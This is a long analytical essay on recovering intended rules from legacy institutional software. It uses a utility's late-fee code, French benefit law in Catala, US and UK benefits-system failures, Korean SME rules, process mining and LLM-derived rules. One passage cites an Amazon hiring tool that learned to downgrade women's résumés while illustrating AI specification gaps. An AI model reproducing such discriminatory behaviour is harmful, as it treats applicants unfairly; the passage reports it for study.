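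A preference for simple purposes also never gets stronger as evidence comes in. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make identical predictions, data can't change their relative probability. In terms of odds:

```
odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under B

÷ chance of the evidence under A)
                        = odds before × 1
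```

An analyst who initially thinks pair B is three times as likely as pair A will still think so after ten million nightly runs, because both pairs predict the same results. Someone with two physical theories that always agree could use either, but an agent's owner has to choose between the pairs, since correcting the threshold is right under pair B and wrong under pair A.

### Whose intention counts

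A program can have several people's intentions behind it, not just the single intention discussed so far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the intentions behind a system usually come from customers, users and other stakeholders, and developers collect them through surveys, prototypes and focus groups. For an old institutional program, the main possible sources are the lawmaker, the first programmer and the present owner.

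Where a law or regulation sets the rule, the policy's owner can't overrule it, however the code came to be written. Where the law leaves a choice, whoever now has authority over the policy decides. The first programmer had no authority over the law or the policy, so their intention matters mainly as evidence of what the owner asked for at the time. In cases that nobody else considered, though, it may be the only intention there ever was.

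Type S shows how much depends on this. The letter might stand for any of the following:

| If S stood for | The exemption came from | Who can end it now |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A discount for the company's employees | Management |
| Social tariff | A regulator's protection for poor households | The regulator |
| Suspended | A programmer's way of handling disputed bills | Management, once disputed bills have another safeguard |

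All three readings are consistent with the same code and the same fees. If S stood for a staff discount that the company has since abolished, an accurate history of the program would support the wrong rule.

### Defects that people rely on

People's reliance on what the code already does complicates matters further. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, every observable behavior will have somebody depending on it, regardless of what was promised in the documentation. People could easily have come to depend on the missing fee on day 30. Some customers may have timed their payments for that day for years, and a debt-collection contractor may have built its schedule around day 31.

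If the utility corrects the threshold, a customer who owes $2,000 and pays on day 30 as usual will get a $30 charge. That is a good reason to give notice, or even to keep the extra day and amend the manual, but it isn't evidence that anyone originally meant to allow the day. American Express's engineers had a category for such cases, "broken-as-usual", and a recovered specification needs one too. If the extra day is listed simply as intended, a later reader will look for a policy that never existed, and if it is listed simply as a bug, somebody may fix it without warning the customers.

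People may also rely on something the program does without the code showing it. If the utility's bereavement team counts the accounts with postcode 99999 to plan its staffing, replacing that postcode with a tidier way of waiving the fee would make the count wrong.

### An exemption whose reason is lost

In 1929 the writer G. K. Chesterton described a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. Chesterton advised finding out why the fence is there first. Programmers often cite "Chesterton's fence" when they come across code like the type S exemption.

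The utility can follow this advice up to a point. It could list the type S accounts and compare them with evidence from outside the program, as step 4 requires, such as old payroll files or a register of households on a social tariff. If most of the account holders were former employees, the staff explanation would become very likely.

The search may also turn up nothing, in which case following Chesterton's rule would mean leaving the fence up forever. The company then has to weigh the harm of wrongly keeping the exemption against the harm of wrongly removing it. Suppose it has 400 type S accounts, 5% of them are late in a given month, and the late accounts owe $200 on average. Keeping the exemption then costs the company 20 fees of $3, or $60 a month. Removing it could mean illegally charging households that a regulator protects, so it makes sense to keep it, at least until somebody asks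 the regulator.

That settles the fees on existing accounts, but an agent that opens new accounts still wouldn't know which customers should be type S. If it copied past practice, it might never assign type S again. That would be right if S marked a staff discount that has been abolished, but wrong if it marked a social tariff. To choose correctly, the agent would need the reason for type S, which has been lost.

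### Seven sources of authority

Code's behaviour alone can't show that a result is correct, so any claim of correctness has to rest on something else. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) review 83 peer-reviewed studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. They distinguish seven sources of authority, meaning what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict.

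The table applies them to one question, whether the late-fee program is right to charge nothing on day 30. The last column shows how many studies rely mainly on each source.

| Source of authority | What it consults | Verdict on the missing fee | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | A written description of intended behaviour | Wrong, by the manual | 35 |
| Implementation-derived | The current code or its existing tests | Right | 17 |
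| Model-parametric | The model's own knowledge | Depends on what the model thinks is usual | 17 |
| Human-elicited | Criteria a person supplies for this judgement | Depends on the billing manager | 7 |
| Reference-differential | A separate program | Wrong, if the other program charges from day 30 | 5 |
| Regression-from-prior-version | An earlier version of the program | Right, if the earlier version charged nothing | 2 |
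| Implicit-intrinsic | Whether the program crashes or produces malformed output | No objection | 0 |

Of the 83 studies, 42 reach their verdicts without any external specification. Mughal and Bilal acknowledge that four overlooked studies could reverse this narrow majority. The figure describes research rather than practice, but it suggests how often people building these tools have had to work without a written statement of what the software should do.

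Working without a specification appeals to owners of legacy code, who often lack one, but the faults they can find depend on what they use instead. An oracle derived from the implementation can detect later changes but not a fault that is already there. Existing tests have the same limit, because the reviewed systems treat them as records of current behaviour. A separate program is a better check the more independent it is, and Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed one well above several versions written by the same model.

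They also separate the source of authority from the mechanism that produces the verdict. A language model used as a judge is a mechanism, and it may base its verdict on a specification, a person's criteria or only its own training. So if a vendor reports that a second model has checked the extracted rules, the utility still has to ask what that model checked them against.

Mughal and Bilal don't claim that their ordering of sources predicts error rates, and a poor specification can be less reliable than a good program. For example, the French housing benefit order gave an amount of €459, but CNAF's working software was presumably the better guide to the amount.

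Rule mining can also make an implementation-derived test look specification-derived. A test based on LF-1 looks specification-derived because LF-1 is a written rule that anyone can inspect, but the justification for LF-1 is line 2 of the program. The test remains implementation-derived until a person with the authority to approve the rule does so on grounds other than the code.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

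AI safety researchers have a similar vocabulary for systems that learn. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in the first post on the company's safety research blog, which Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced that September. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the three terms with a robot that has to move a mug:

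- The **ideal specification** is what the designer really wants, which is for the mug to arrive on time with nothing broken.
- The **design specification** is what the designer actually builds in, such as a formula that penalizes slowness and rewards keeping a distance from other objects.
- The **revealed specification** is what the robot turns out to do.

The ideal specification corresponds to intended behaviour. The revealed specification corresponds to implemented behaviour if the system is the program alone, and to practised behaviour if the system includes the staff. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, said when the terms were new that the discrepancy between the two also occurs outside machine learning, and even outside software.

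The distinction is useful because people often use "specification" for both what was intended and the written version of it. DeepMind's *Robust and verified AI*, for example, defines a bug as behaviour inconsistent with "the specification, i.e. the intended functionality". If the utility's manual is out of date, the written specification differs from the intended functionality, and the program could have a bug by one standard but not the other.

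The robot's designer starts with a wish and tries to write it down. Someone recovering rules from legacy code works in the opposite direction, inferring what people wanted from what the system does. If an agent then receives the extracted rules as its instructions, the old program's revealed specification becomes the new agent's design specification without anyone having checked it against the ideal specification.

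Rudner and Toner describe a similar case involving data, in which Amazon trained a tool to rate job applicants using the résumés of people it had already hired. The company wanted to find strong candidates, but the tool learned to favor candidates who resembled past hires, and it marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The past decisions accurately recorded what Amazon had done, including practices it would not have wanted to repeat.

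Rudner and Toner discuss inverse reward design, a technique in which a system treats its stated objective as evidence of what its designers want rather than as definitive. In experiments this made systems more cautious and more willing to accept correction, but Rudner and Toner warn that such methods are hard to apply and guarantee nothing. An agent that treated LF-3 this way would have some reason to ask about postcode 99999 before replacing it with a widow's real address.

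## How far institutional code departs from law and written policy

Public agencies are the best place to find out how far old code departs from what it was meant to do. A utility's manual has only the authority the company gives it, but a benefits agency's program is supposed to carry out a law that anyone can read, and the law normally overrides the program where they differ. The most detailed attempt to examine this gap comes from France.

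### Rebuilding the French housing benefit

The project that found the mistaken €459 in the housing benefit order had the larger aim of comparing the agency's program with the law behind it. More than 5.5 million people receive the benefit, which costs about €18 billion a year. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) count six calculation methods, four formulas and many exceptional cases, built up by reforms since 1945.

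The researchers wanted to read the program. CNAF had published the code of Cristal, which mixes COBOL with a software-engineering toolkit, but the researchers judged it unreadable. A newer component, from about 2018, was unpublished and written in a proprietary Oracle language. The project's main article, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, says simply that the researchers lacked access to the source code.

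So they wrote their own version in Catala. A lawyer and a programmer worked together for 50 hours, placing each passage of law next to the code for it. Legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. The team also held four interviews with ten officials from the government departments responsible for housing, the budget and social security. CNAF's IT department gave the team few answers.

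The article identifies three types of "micro-choice" that developers make without anyone noticing when they translate law into code: imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. Some of these choices show up in the forms that claimants fill in. One form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because that date makes the calculation easier. Another choice simplifies the questions about family circumstances in a way that could confuse people. A borderline case between two variants of the benefit works out in the claimant's favour, possibly without anyone having noticed. The slides don't sort these examples into the three types, but the family question is presumably a simplification and the borderline case may be an invisibilization.

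The study shows that a program can contain policy decisions that no policymaker made. It doesn't show that Cristal pays the wrong amounts, because the team identified the choices through legal analysis and interviews and didn't compare the two programs' results on real claims.

The interviews also cast doubt on using the law as an independent standard for the code. Public-works engineers at the housing ministry, rather than lawyers, write the regulations for the calculation, and the result is closer to a technical standard than to a political text. The researchers came to see errors in the published texts, such as the €459, as a normal part of this work. If CNAF says it can't implement a regulation, the ministry rewrites it, so the code and the regulation may agree because the regulation was changed to suit the code.

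The supervising ministries don't have a good way to check either. Merigoux and colleagues report that the ministries can't see CNAF's source code and lack the expertise to inspect or replicate it. The ministries set targets for improving the system, but CNAF chooses what those targets are.

### A missing rule in the family benefits code

An earlier test of Catala found an actual bug. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) translated the rules for French family benefits, which are spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. They ran some test cases through both their program and the government's online simulator, and the results matched.

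The simulator had no option for a child in the custody of social services, so the researchers read the source code, which they describe as part of OpenFisca, an open-source project that models tax and benefit rules. The relevant file was 365 lines of Python. Article L755-12 of the Code says that the income cap on family benefits does not apply to single-child families in overseas territories. OpenFisca had left out this exception, and its developers added it after the researchers reported the problem.

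This bug was in the code for a simulator, and there is no evidence that Cristal had the same fault. At worst, some overseas families got a wrong estimate. The paper's abstract calls it a bug in the "official implementation", which could be misread to mean that CNAF was underpaying families.

How the omission was found matters more for rule recovery. Comparing the code with the law article by article exposed it, whereas the test cases had shown no difference. Either none of those cases combined an overseas address, one child and a high income, or the live simulator differed from the published code.

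Merigoux and colleagues also interviewed programmers and lawyers at a large French administration about how such gaps arise. The lawyers are supposed to turn the law into a detailed specification in ordinary language, which the programmers then turn into code, often without ever looking at the law. But the specification tends to be ambiguous or incomplete, and the programmers spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it means. The answers may be recorded only in the code. The lawyers also write the test cases, but budget limits affect the number and quality of the tests.

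### Colorado, Tennessee and Universal Credit

The best-known case of wrongly coded law is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decided eligibility for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and welfare payments. *Technological Due Process* (Danielle Citron, 2008) reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Another required caseworkers to ask applicants whether they were beggars, although no law called for the question.

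Citron also reports hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations, and attributes many of them to the 900 miscoded rules, though some had other causes.

In Tennessee's case, data errors and faulty rules are harder to separate. TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, has used an automated eligibility system since 2019 that cost more than $400 million, with Deloitte as the main contractor. Thirty-five adults and children who had lost coverage or been refused it sued in 2020. In August 2024 a federal district judge, Waverly Crenshaw, ruled for them in what had become a class action, finding that TennCare had violated their rights. According to the ruling, the system often failed to load the appropriate data, assigned people to the wrong households and made incorrect decisions about eligibility. The failure to load data is a data error, but the wrong households and decisions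 could have come from either bad data or a badly coded rule, such as one about who belongs to a household. Comparing the code with the law would detect only the faulty rules.

In Britain, the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity, compared the regulations for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, with what claimants could do online. Its report, *You Reap What You Code* (2023), found that the regulations let some people claim up to a month in advance, but the online system didn't. The regulations also allow some claims to be backdated by up to a month, but the claim form didn't ask the questions that would identify who qualified. Both errors are in what the system lets people ask for, and the payment formula could still be correct, so an analyst who extracted rules only from the calculation would miss them.

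CPAG also helped bring a case about a fault in the Universal Credit rules themselves, which base payments on earnings in a monthly assessment period. Some claimants' paydays moved when they fell on a weekend or bank holiday, so two months' wages counted in one period and none in the next. The wages were recorded correctly, and the program did what the government understood the regulations to require. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government had been irrational in not making an exception for these claimants, so both the regulations and the program needed to change.

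### No base rate for errors

These cases don't show how often institutional code departs from the law, because they were studied after they had gone wrong. Colorado's 900 rules are also hard to interpret without the total number of rules in the system. That count would be alarming in a system with 2,000 rules and much less so in one with 50,000, though the harm to the patients concerned would be the same.

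Estimating how often institutional code departs from the law would require taking a random sample of rules from working systems, restating each from the law, and counting how many differ. No published audit seems to have done this. Merigoux (2023), in *Experience report*, notes that few projects have tried to replicate a program already used by a public administration, because most projects coded parts of the law that no agency had automated.

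Audits of payments come closest to a random sample of these departures. In SNAP, the US food stamp programme, reviewers recheck a random selection of cases each month, and the national payment error rate for fiscal year 2024 was 10.9%. But this rate combines mistakes by applicants, caseworkers and software. It also doesn't measure how many rules are wrong, because one wrong rule can cause thousands of wrong payments or none.

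French income tax provides some reassuring evidence. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes a new implementation based on the tax authority's own code, and the authority agreed to start replacing its old infrastructure with it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that this implementation passes all 476 usable tests that lawyers had written for the 2018 tax year, so its results match the lawyers' in those cases. However, the authority presumably corrects its program when it fails these tests, so a perfect score is unsurprising and doesn't show whether the code is correct in untested situations.

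Bae's study comes closest to giving a rate of departure from the law in cases that nobody selected for failure. Korean law gives small and medium enterprises various benefits, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote a program from the law and compared its results with 10,901 of these statements, from 1,677 companies over nine years. The program agreed with 89.1% of the statements.

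The remaining 11% is the share of cases in which Bae's program disagreed with companies' statements about themselves, so it doesn't measure errors in government software. It isn't the program's error rate either, because most of the disagreements seem to come from missing facts rather than from misreading the law. Bae looked at 60 of the 1,183 disagreements and found that about 32% pointed to a test of companies' independence from larger groups, which the program leaves out, and 27% to a grace period that a company had used up before the data began. Any audit of agency code would have to sort its mismatches in the same way before reporting an error rate.

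### Starting from the text

If an authoritative text exists, an institution could derive the specification from it and use the old code only as a check. That way, the agent would not inherit a rule merely because a programmer once wrote it.

The work looks manageable. The French team estimated that 106 pages of law took one and a half to two months of one person's time in total. At that pace, the French tax code, at roughly 3,500 pages, would take one person about four to five and a half years. Tax law may well be harder than housing benefit law, and somebody has to keep the result up to date, but the effort is still small compared with the size of these systems.

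Language models could reduce the work further. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) gave models single provisions of French law, along with human-written declarations of variables and data types, and asked for the Catala code. The best model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder they trained on 416 examples, produced grammatically valid code for 93% of 89 test provisions. GPT-4.1 reached 89% with sixteen examples in the prompt and 2% with none.

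Valid code can still encode the wrong rule. The study's main scores measure how closely the output resembles the human translation, and the researchers didn't run the code. Resemblance is a poor measure of correctness, because "up to 30 April" scores lower when the human translation has "before 1 May", even though the two mean the same. Individual outputs are more informative. One omitted an exception that began "except in the case of", and another extended a provision to the end of the year when it should have ended on 1 October 2023. Lorenzo and colleagues don't claim that such code is usable as it stands.

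The model invented dates partly because of how the task was set up. Some passages it was given contained no end date, presumably because a later order had set it. A person who knew that would look for the order, but a model working from one passage can only guess.

Newer models do much better when they have all the relevant provisions. In November 2026, Bae had four models write programs for the Korean rules. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received the statute, the subordinate rules and the transitional provisions in force on the right date, its programs agreed with Bae's own program on 98.9% of cases, but with the companies' statements on only 89.0%.

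A test that used Bae's program as the gold standard would therefore have made the models look almost perfect. Some of the difference is inevitable, since a faithful copy of a program that matches 89.1% of the statements will match about as many. But an institution that scores a model against its own analyst's work would have the same problem, because a misreading shared by the model and the analyst wouldn't lower the score.

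Gemini's answers also matched those of Bae's program on 93.9% of cases when it received no legal text, so it must have learned much of the law in training. A utility's late-fee manual is unlikely to be in any model's training data, so results on national law may overstate how well the method works on such documents.

For internal policies, the closest evidence comes from the data company Centific. *SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns clients' guidelines for labelling data into rules, and then into working documents such as instructions for staff. It successfully processed 115 of 120 documents and extracted 3,896 rules, each with a permanent identifier and a link to its source. A language model scores each rule for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and doubtful rules, 28.6% of the total, go to a manager.

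SAGE also found 1,040 gaps in the guidelines, about nine per document, and 113 contradictions. It writes a specific question about each gap for a manager, whose answer can become a new rule. The whole process took 70 to 85 minutes for one complex document, including 23 to 31 minutes of human work. Managers had estimated that the same work would take almost 24 hours by hand.

The accuracy figures deserve less weight than the gap count. Sedigin and colleagues report that 3.2% of the rules were hallucinated, against 15.7% for a single pass without the checks. But there was no gold standard, so a rule counts as hallucinated only if no sentence in the source resembles it. A rule with "more than 30 days" in place of the source's "30 days or more" would pass. The gap count may be incomplete, because the system can find only the gaps that a model detects when reading the text. The old code may have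 filled others that neither the drafters nor the model thought of.

### Gaps that only the code had filled

Dates are a common source of gaps in written rules. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, discuss a US tax rule that applies to sales "not later than 2 years after" a spouse's death. If the spouse died on 29 February 2004, there is no matching date in 2006. Java's standard date library gives 28 February 2006, and a common Unix tool gives 1 March. A lawyer would see the problem and look for a precedent, but a programmer may not know that the program is returning one of two possible dates.

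The law on housing benefit has the same gap. Three articles compare a claimant's age with a fixed age, but none specifies when someone born on 29 February has a birthday in a non-leap year. Monat and colleagues chose 1 March for the Catala version and tried to ask the agencies what they do. They thought it might be better to calculate both ways and use whichever result favours the claimant, in keeping with a general principle of French social security law. They also found 18 other date calculations in the program whose results could depend on how dates are rounded, although ten of these could cause problems only for dates before 2023.

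Some laws specify how to round dates. The French code of civil procedure, for example, rounds deadlines down. But each such rule has a narrow scope, and other branches of law may round up or leave the question open. For benefits, the answer may be in an agency's own software, which outsiders can't always see. France's unemployment agency published part of its code but left out the library that handles dates.

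The old code is most useful as a check where the law is silent, but comparing it with a new program reveals a gap only if the two happen to fill it differently. Suppose an agency's old program is in Java and a team writes a new one from the law in Python, using a popular add-on for dates. By default, both treat a February 29 birthday as February 28 in non-leap years. The programs will agree, so the comparison won't show that the law is silent and that the result came from a software library's default.

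Catala's date library reduces this risk by stopping with an error whenever a date needs rounding, unless the programmer has specified a direction. The programmer should also record a justification, such as a legal reference. Any specification derived from text would benefit from the same approach, with a visible blank instead of a default wherever the text doesn't give an answer.

Some gaps are harder to see because the text appears to give an answer. In 2015 Korea made it harder to qualify as a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), but let companies that already had that status keep it until 31 March 2018. One sentence adds that these companies "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the law's ordinary three-year grace period. This could mean that they can't use the grace period until their special protection ends, or that they can never use it. A company that was too big in 2018 would keep its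 status for three more years under the first reading but lose it immediately under the second.

Bae found no ruling or official guidance on the point. The two readings give different results for 189 of the companies' statements, and 130 of those follow the stricter reading. Most of the other 59 had merely repeated the previous year's wording. A practising lawyer also preferred the stricter reading. The statements are good evidence of how companies understood the sentence, but a court could still decide either way.

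Even trained lawyers fill such gaps differently. Bae cites an Australian study in which legally trained people coded parts of the Copyright Act, and their versions differed unless they had first agreed on the key terms. An institution that has only one person or one model derive the specification will get one version and no sign that others were possible.

### From mismatches to questions

After the text-derived specification and the old program have run on the same cases, each difference in their results needs an explanation. There will usually be far fewer questions to answer than differences. All 189 disputed Korean cases depend on the meaning of one sentence, and the independence test would probably explain about a third of the other disagreements. Grouping the differences by cause before anyone reviews them makes the work feasible for a small team.

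The cases in this section and the utility's late fee lead to quite different questions:

| Case | Text | Program or practice | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas family with one child | No income cap | OpenFisca applied the cap | None, once someone has read the article |
| Amount in the housing benefit order | €459 | Presumably €59.47 | Will the ministry correct the order? |
| Birthday on 29 February | Silent | Depends on the date library | Which day counts, and on what authority? |
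| Korean company after March 2018 | Two readings | Mostly the stricter one | Which reading is right? |
| Two wages in one assessment period | Both count, as the government read it | Both counted | Should there be an exception? |
| Late fee, postcode 99999 | Silent | No fee | Does the company want to waive this fee, and for whom? |

Only the first is a coding error that a programmer could correct alone. The others need someone with authority over the rule, whether a ministry, a court or the company's management. Comparing the text with the program would not reveal the fifth, because the two agreed. It came up only because claimants complained.

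Sending a concrete case with the question helps. Monat and colleagues built their analyzer to produce such a case whenever it finds an ambiguous date, so that developers can ask their legal department before a real claimant is affected. They expect some developers to wait for an incident instead. Even then, finding out the institution's policy can be hard, because the people who write the code are separated from the people who decide policy, a divide the French researchers call the frontier of automation.

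Getting an answer may be the slowest part. Centific's managers could settle a document's gaps in 8 to 12 minutes because the questions came to them in a queue and they had the authority to decide. The French researchers, working from outside, had to write to the agencies and wait. An institution recovering its own rules can set up a queue like Centific's, provided it knows who owns each rule. For the housing benefit, the questions would go to the engineers at the ministry, who might then ask CNAF what its software can do.

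## Exceptions that staff handle outside the code

After a flood, the utility's supervisors reverse the late fees of affected customers. Neither the manual nor the program mentions floods, so an analyst can find this practice only by looking at what the staff do.

A tacit exception is a departure from the general rule that staff make reliably but that isn't written in any document or program. Flood relief is one example. The bereavement waiver is partly tacit, because the program removes the fee for postcode 99999 but the rule for which customers should get that postcode isn't written down. The type S exemption isn't tacit, because it is written in line 2 of the program and only the reason for it is missing.

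### Four kinds of trace

How easily an analyst can find an exception depends on the trace it leaves. As an example of the hardest kind to find, suppose the utility's clerks also hold back disconnection letters to a few homes where they know somebody depends on a dialysis machine.

| Trace | Example | What an analyst can recover | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A branch in the code | Type S accounts pay no late fee | The exact condition and its effect | The reason, and who should be type S |
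| A data value with a private meaning | Clerks enter postcode 99999 | Which accounts have the value | That it stands for a bereavement |
| An override in a log | Supervisors reverse fees after floods | The account, the amount and the date | The reason, and the limits of the relief |
| Nothing but memory | Clerks hold back letters from homes with dialysis machines | At most, that some letters never went out | Everything else |

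The bereavement waiver is unusually easy to find because it has both a data value and a branch that tests for that value. Many private codes have no such branch. If clerks typed a full stop after the surname of anyone who was hard of hearing, no program would test for it, so slicing the code would not find it. Someone cleaning the customer records before a migration would probably delete the full stops as typing errors.

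### When the written procedure stops the work

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes how staff deal with a case that the procedure doesn't fit. In the summer of 1979, Suchman recorded conversations in the accounting office of a large corporation. Before paying a supplier, a clerk had to match three documents: the purchase order, the receiving department's record of what had arrived, and the supplier's invoice. After paying, the office filed all three behind a copy of the check.

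The recorded case began with an overdue invoice for two of the eight items on an order. The purchase order was missing. All eight items had arrived, but the file showed payment for only two of the other six. The supplier said the overdue invoice was the last one, which left four items that nobody seemed to have paid for. Then the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was only a second page, and that its $117 of tax didn't match the goods listed on it. She and her supervisor concluded that the missing first page covered the other four items and that the office had already paid for them.

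The procedure didn't allow the office to pay the overdue bill without the purchase order. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier and offer to pay the bill in exchange for the missing page. According to Suchman, the office paid as though the record were complete and filled in the documents afterwards. She doesn't regard this as faking. The staff wanted to pay what they owed and to have a file that justified the payment, and they achieved both.

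This was one episode in one office, and Suchman calls the study suggestive rather than exhaustive. But it shows how records can mislead someone trying to learn a procedure from them. An analyst who opened the completed file would find the usual documents supporting the check, and might conclude that the office never pays without them. The dates might be the only sign that a page had arrived after the payment.

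Trade unions have long known that written procedures depend on this kind of help. In a work-to-rule, employees do exactly what the rules require and nothing more, and the work slows down or stops.

Software can apply a rule to the letter without anyone intending it. *New Technologies, Old Rights* (Howe, 2025) describes how Missouri handled food stamp applications. Applicants had to complete an interview, usually by calling an overloaded call center, and the state's computer automatically denied any application still without one on the 30th day. Nobody checked whether the applicant had tried to call. One applicant, Mary Holmes, was once number 692 in the queue and waited four hours without reaching anyone. She contacted the call center at least 13 times over the next month, and the state then denied her application for lack of an interview. A federal court ruled in May 2024 that such denials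 were unlawful. Howe worked on the case for the applicants.

New York City's food stamp program shows how a rule can leave out a condition because the usual way of working already guarantees it. Federal rules from 1978 require agencies to screen for urgent cases, which must receive benefits within seven days. In 1998 most of the city's applicants filed, had their interview and got a decision in a single office visit, so nobody needed a rule giving them a chance to be interviewed. Most people now apply online and then have to get through by phone for the interview. In 2024 the city and the applicants' lawyers disagreed about whether the city owed anything within seven days to someone who hadn't yet had an interview. They settled without a ruling on the question.

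The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the general account of such work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too little time for their cases, and their rules don't fit every case. Lipsky argued that the routines they develop to cope become, in effect, the policy that the public receives. An official may bend a rule to help a widow, but may also discourage difficult applicants to shorten a queue. An analyst who copies practice will copy both kinds of behavior.

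### Rebuilding practice from event logs

Process mining is a set of techniques for working out how an organization handles its cases from the records its systems keep. It starts with an event log, in which each entry gives a case number, an activity and a time. Here is an invented log for five of the utility's customers, all more than 30 days late:

| Account | Events, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reminder, fee charged, payment |
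| 2 | Reminder, fee charged, payment |
| 3 | Reminder, fee charged, fee reversed, payment |
| 4 | Reminder, postcode changed, payment |
| 5 | Reminder, fee charged, fee reversed, payment |

A simple method counts how often one activity directly follows another. After a reminder, the next activity is a fee four times and a change of postcode once. After a fee, it is a payment twice and a reversal twice. The analyst can draw these counts as arrows between activities to make a map of the process. If the analyst takes "reminder, fee, payment" as the expected path, accounts 3, 4 and 5 deviate from it.

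The analyst can also test possible rules against the log. Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, use two standard measures:

```
support     =  cases where the rule applies and holds / all cases
confidence  =  cases where the rule applies and holds / cases where it applies
```

For the five accounts, three possible rules score as follows:

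| Possible rule | Applies | Holds | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a reminder, there is a fee | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| After a fee, there is a reversal | 4 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Before a reversal, there is a fee | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |

The rule with 100% confidence is trivial, since nobody can reverse a fee that doesn't exist. The rule with 50% confidence is more informative, because it suggests that some condition, which the log doesn't contain, separates the fees supervisors reverse from the ones they leave alone. If the analyst adds a flood map and finds that accounts 3 and 5 are the only two in the flooded district, the rule "after a fee in a flooded district, there is a reversal" has 100% confidence. With so few accounts, this could easily be a coincidence. If supervisors had reversed two of the four fees at random, they would have picked those two one time in six.

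Account 4 is harder because its record looks like that of somebody who moved house. Its path might not appear at all on a map made from a real log, since many process-mining methods leave out rare paths to keep the map readable. Thirty bereavement waivers among thousands of late accounts could easily be left out.

A deviation can also be a fault in the log. Norouzifar and colleagues illustrate their method with five insurance claims. One of them was canceled, but the log has no record of its creation. Staff may have skipped that step, or the system may have failed to record it.

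### Asking the people who do the work

Norouzifar and colleagues propose combining the log with what experts know. An expert describes the process in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into rules such as "a payment must follow a payment order". The software then excludes maps of the process that contradict these rules. In a test with 31 known rules, each phrased in three ways, the two strongest models recovered 95–98% of the rules when their prompts included examples. But only 75–89% of the rules they produced were correct.

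The whole method was tested on a log of 144,046 claims at UWV, the Dutch agency for unemployment and disability benefits. An expert first described the process without seeing a map of it, and included a step that didn't exist. The model generated six questions, one of which exposed that mistake, and then 18 rules, which hardly improved the map. Once the expert saw the map, they readily found problems with it. For instance, one kind of hold should never apply to a claim that is later rejected, and nobody should be able to withdraw a claim twice. This feedback led to six more rules, and a second look led to another.

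Seven of the 25 rules emerged only when the expert had an error to correct. The utility could likewise show supervisors a map on which every late customer pays the fee and ask what is wrong with it. This may prompt someone to mention floods when a request to describe the process would not.

The UWV study is less useful on exceptions. The researchers judged each map by the expert's opinion and by a reference model experts had helped draw, so a better score means closer agreement with how experts think the process should work. If staff sometimes make an exception to a rule the expert states as "never", the method can remove that exception from the map even though it appears in the log.

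The rule language is also poorly suited to exceptions, because it allows "always", "never" and "at most once" but not "sometimes". To test how models handle vague input, the researchers wrote a sentence saying that a new loan offer may follow a canceled application "in certain rare situations". They consider this too vague to become a rule, but staff would naturally describe most exceptions this way. Given 12 vague or faulty sentences, OpenAI's o3 nearly always asked a relevant question or declined to write a rule, while GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek Chat consistently wrote rules anyway. All three models are from 2025.

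### Habits and rules

Suppose the log shows that clerks nearly always answer letters before phone messages, and nearly always enter 99999 for a bereaved customer. Both practices are regular, but only the second belongs in a specification. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished habits from rules. A group has a habit if its members behave alike, but it has a rule only if they also treat departing from the behaviour as a fault and a good reason for criticism, and regard the behaviour as a standard for themselves as well as for others.

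If a clerk answers the phone messages first one morning, nobody minds. If a new clerk lets a widow's fee stand, a colleague will probably tell the clerk she should have entered 99999, and she will accept the correction. The test also helps identify shared errors. Suppose a badly labeled screen has led all the clerks to record the date on a letter instead of the date it arrived. If they learned what the field was for, they would say they had been doing it wrong, rather than fault a clerk who entered the arrival date.

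An event log records what people did but not how their colleagues reacted, so confidence and support calculated from it can't distinguish a rule from a habit. An analyst can ask the clerks what they would say to someone who departed from the usual practice. In some kinds of work, colleagues' criticism of such departures is already on record.

In software teams, for example, developers comment on one another's changes before accepting them. GA technologies, a Japanese property-technology company, turns these comments into rules that an AI reviewer, Kleene, applies to later changes. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) follows the rules from the original comments to their use.

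The company collected 3,579 comment threads and filtered them for general usefulness. It then gave a model the same change without the human comment and allowed it up to three attempts to make the same point. Points the model made on its own didn't need a rule. In 627 of 974 recorded tests (64%), the model never made the reviewer's point, which suggests that much of what these reviewers knew was specific to the company. The process produced 544 rules.

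Over 65 days, 464 of the rules were in projects where Kleene's rule-based reviewer ran at least once. The results for these rules were:

| Stage | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene cited the rule in a draft comment | 259 | 55.8% |
| Kleene didn't withhold at least one such comment | 195 | 42.0% |
| A recorded code change followed | 94 | 20.3% |

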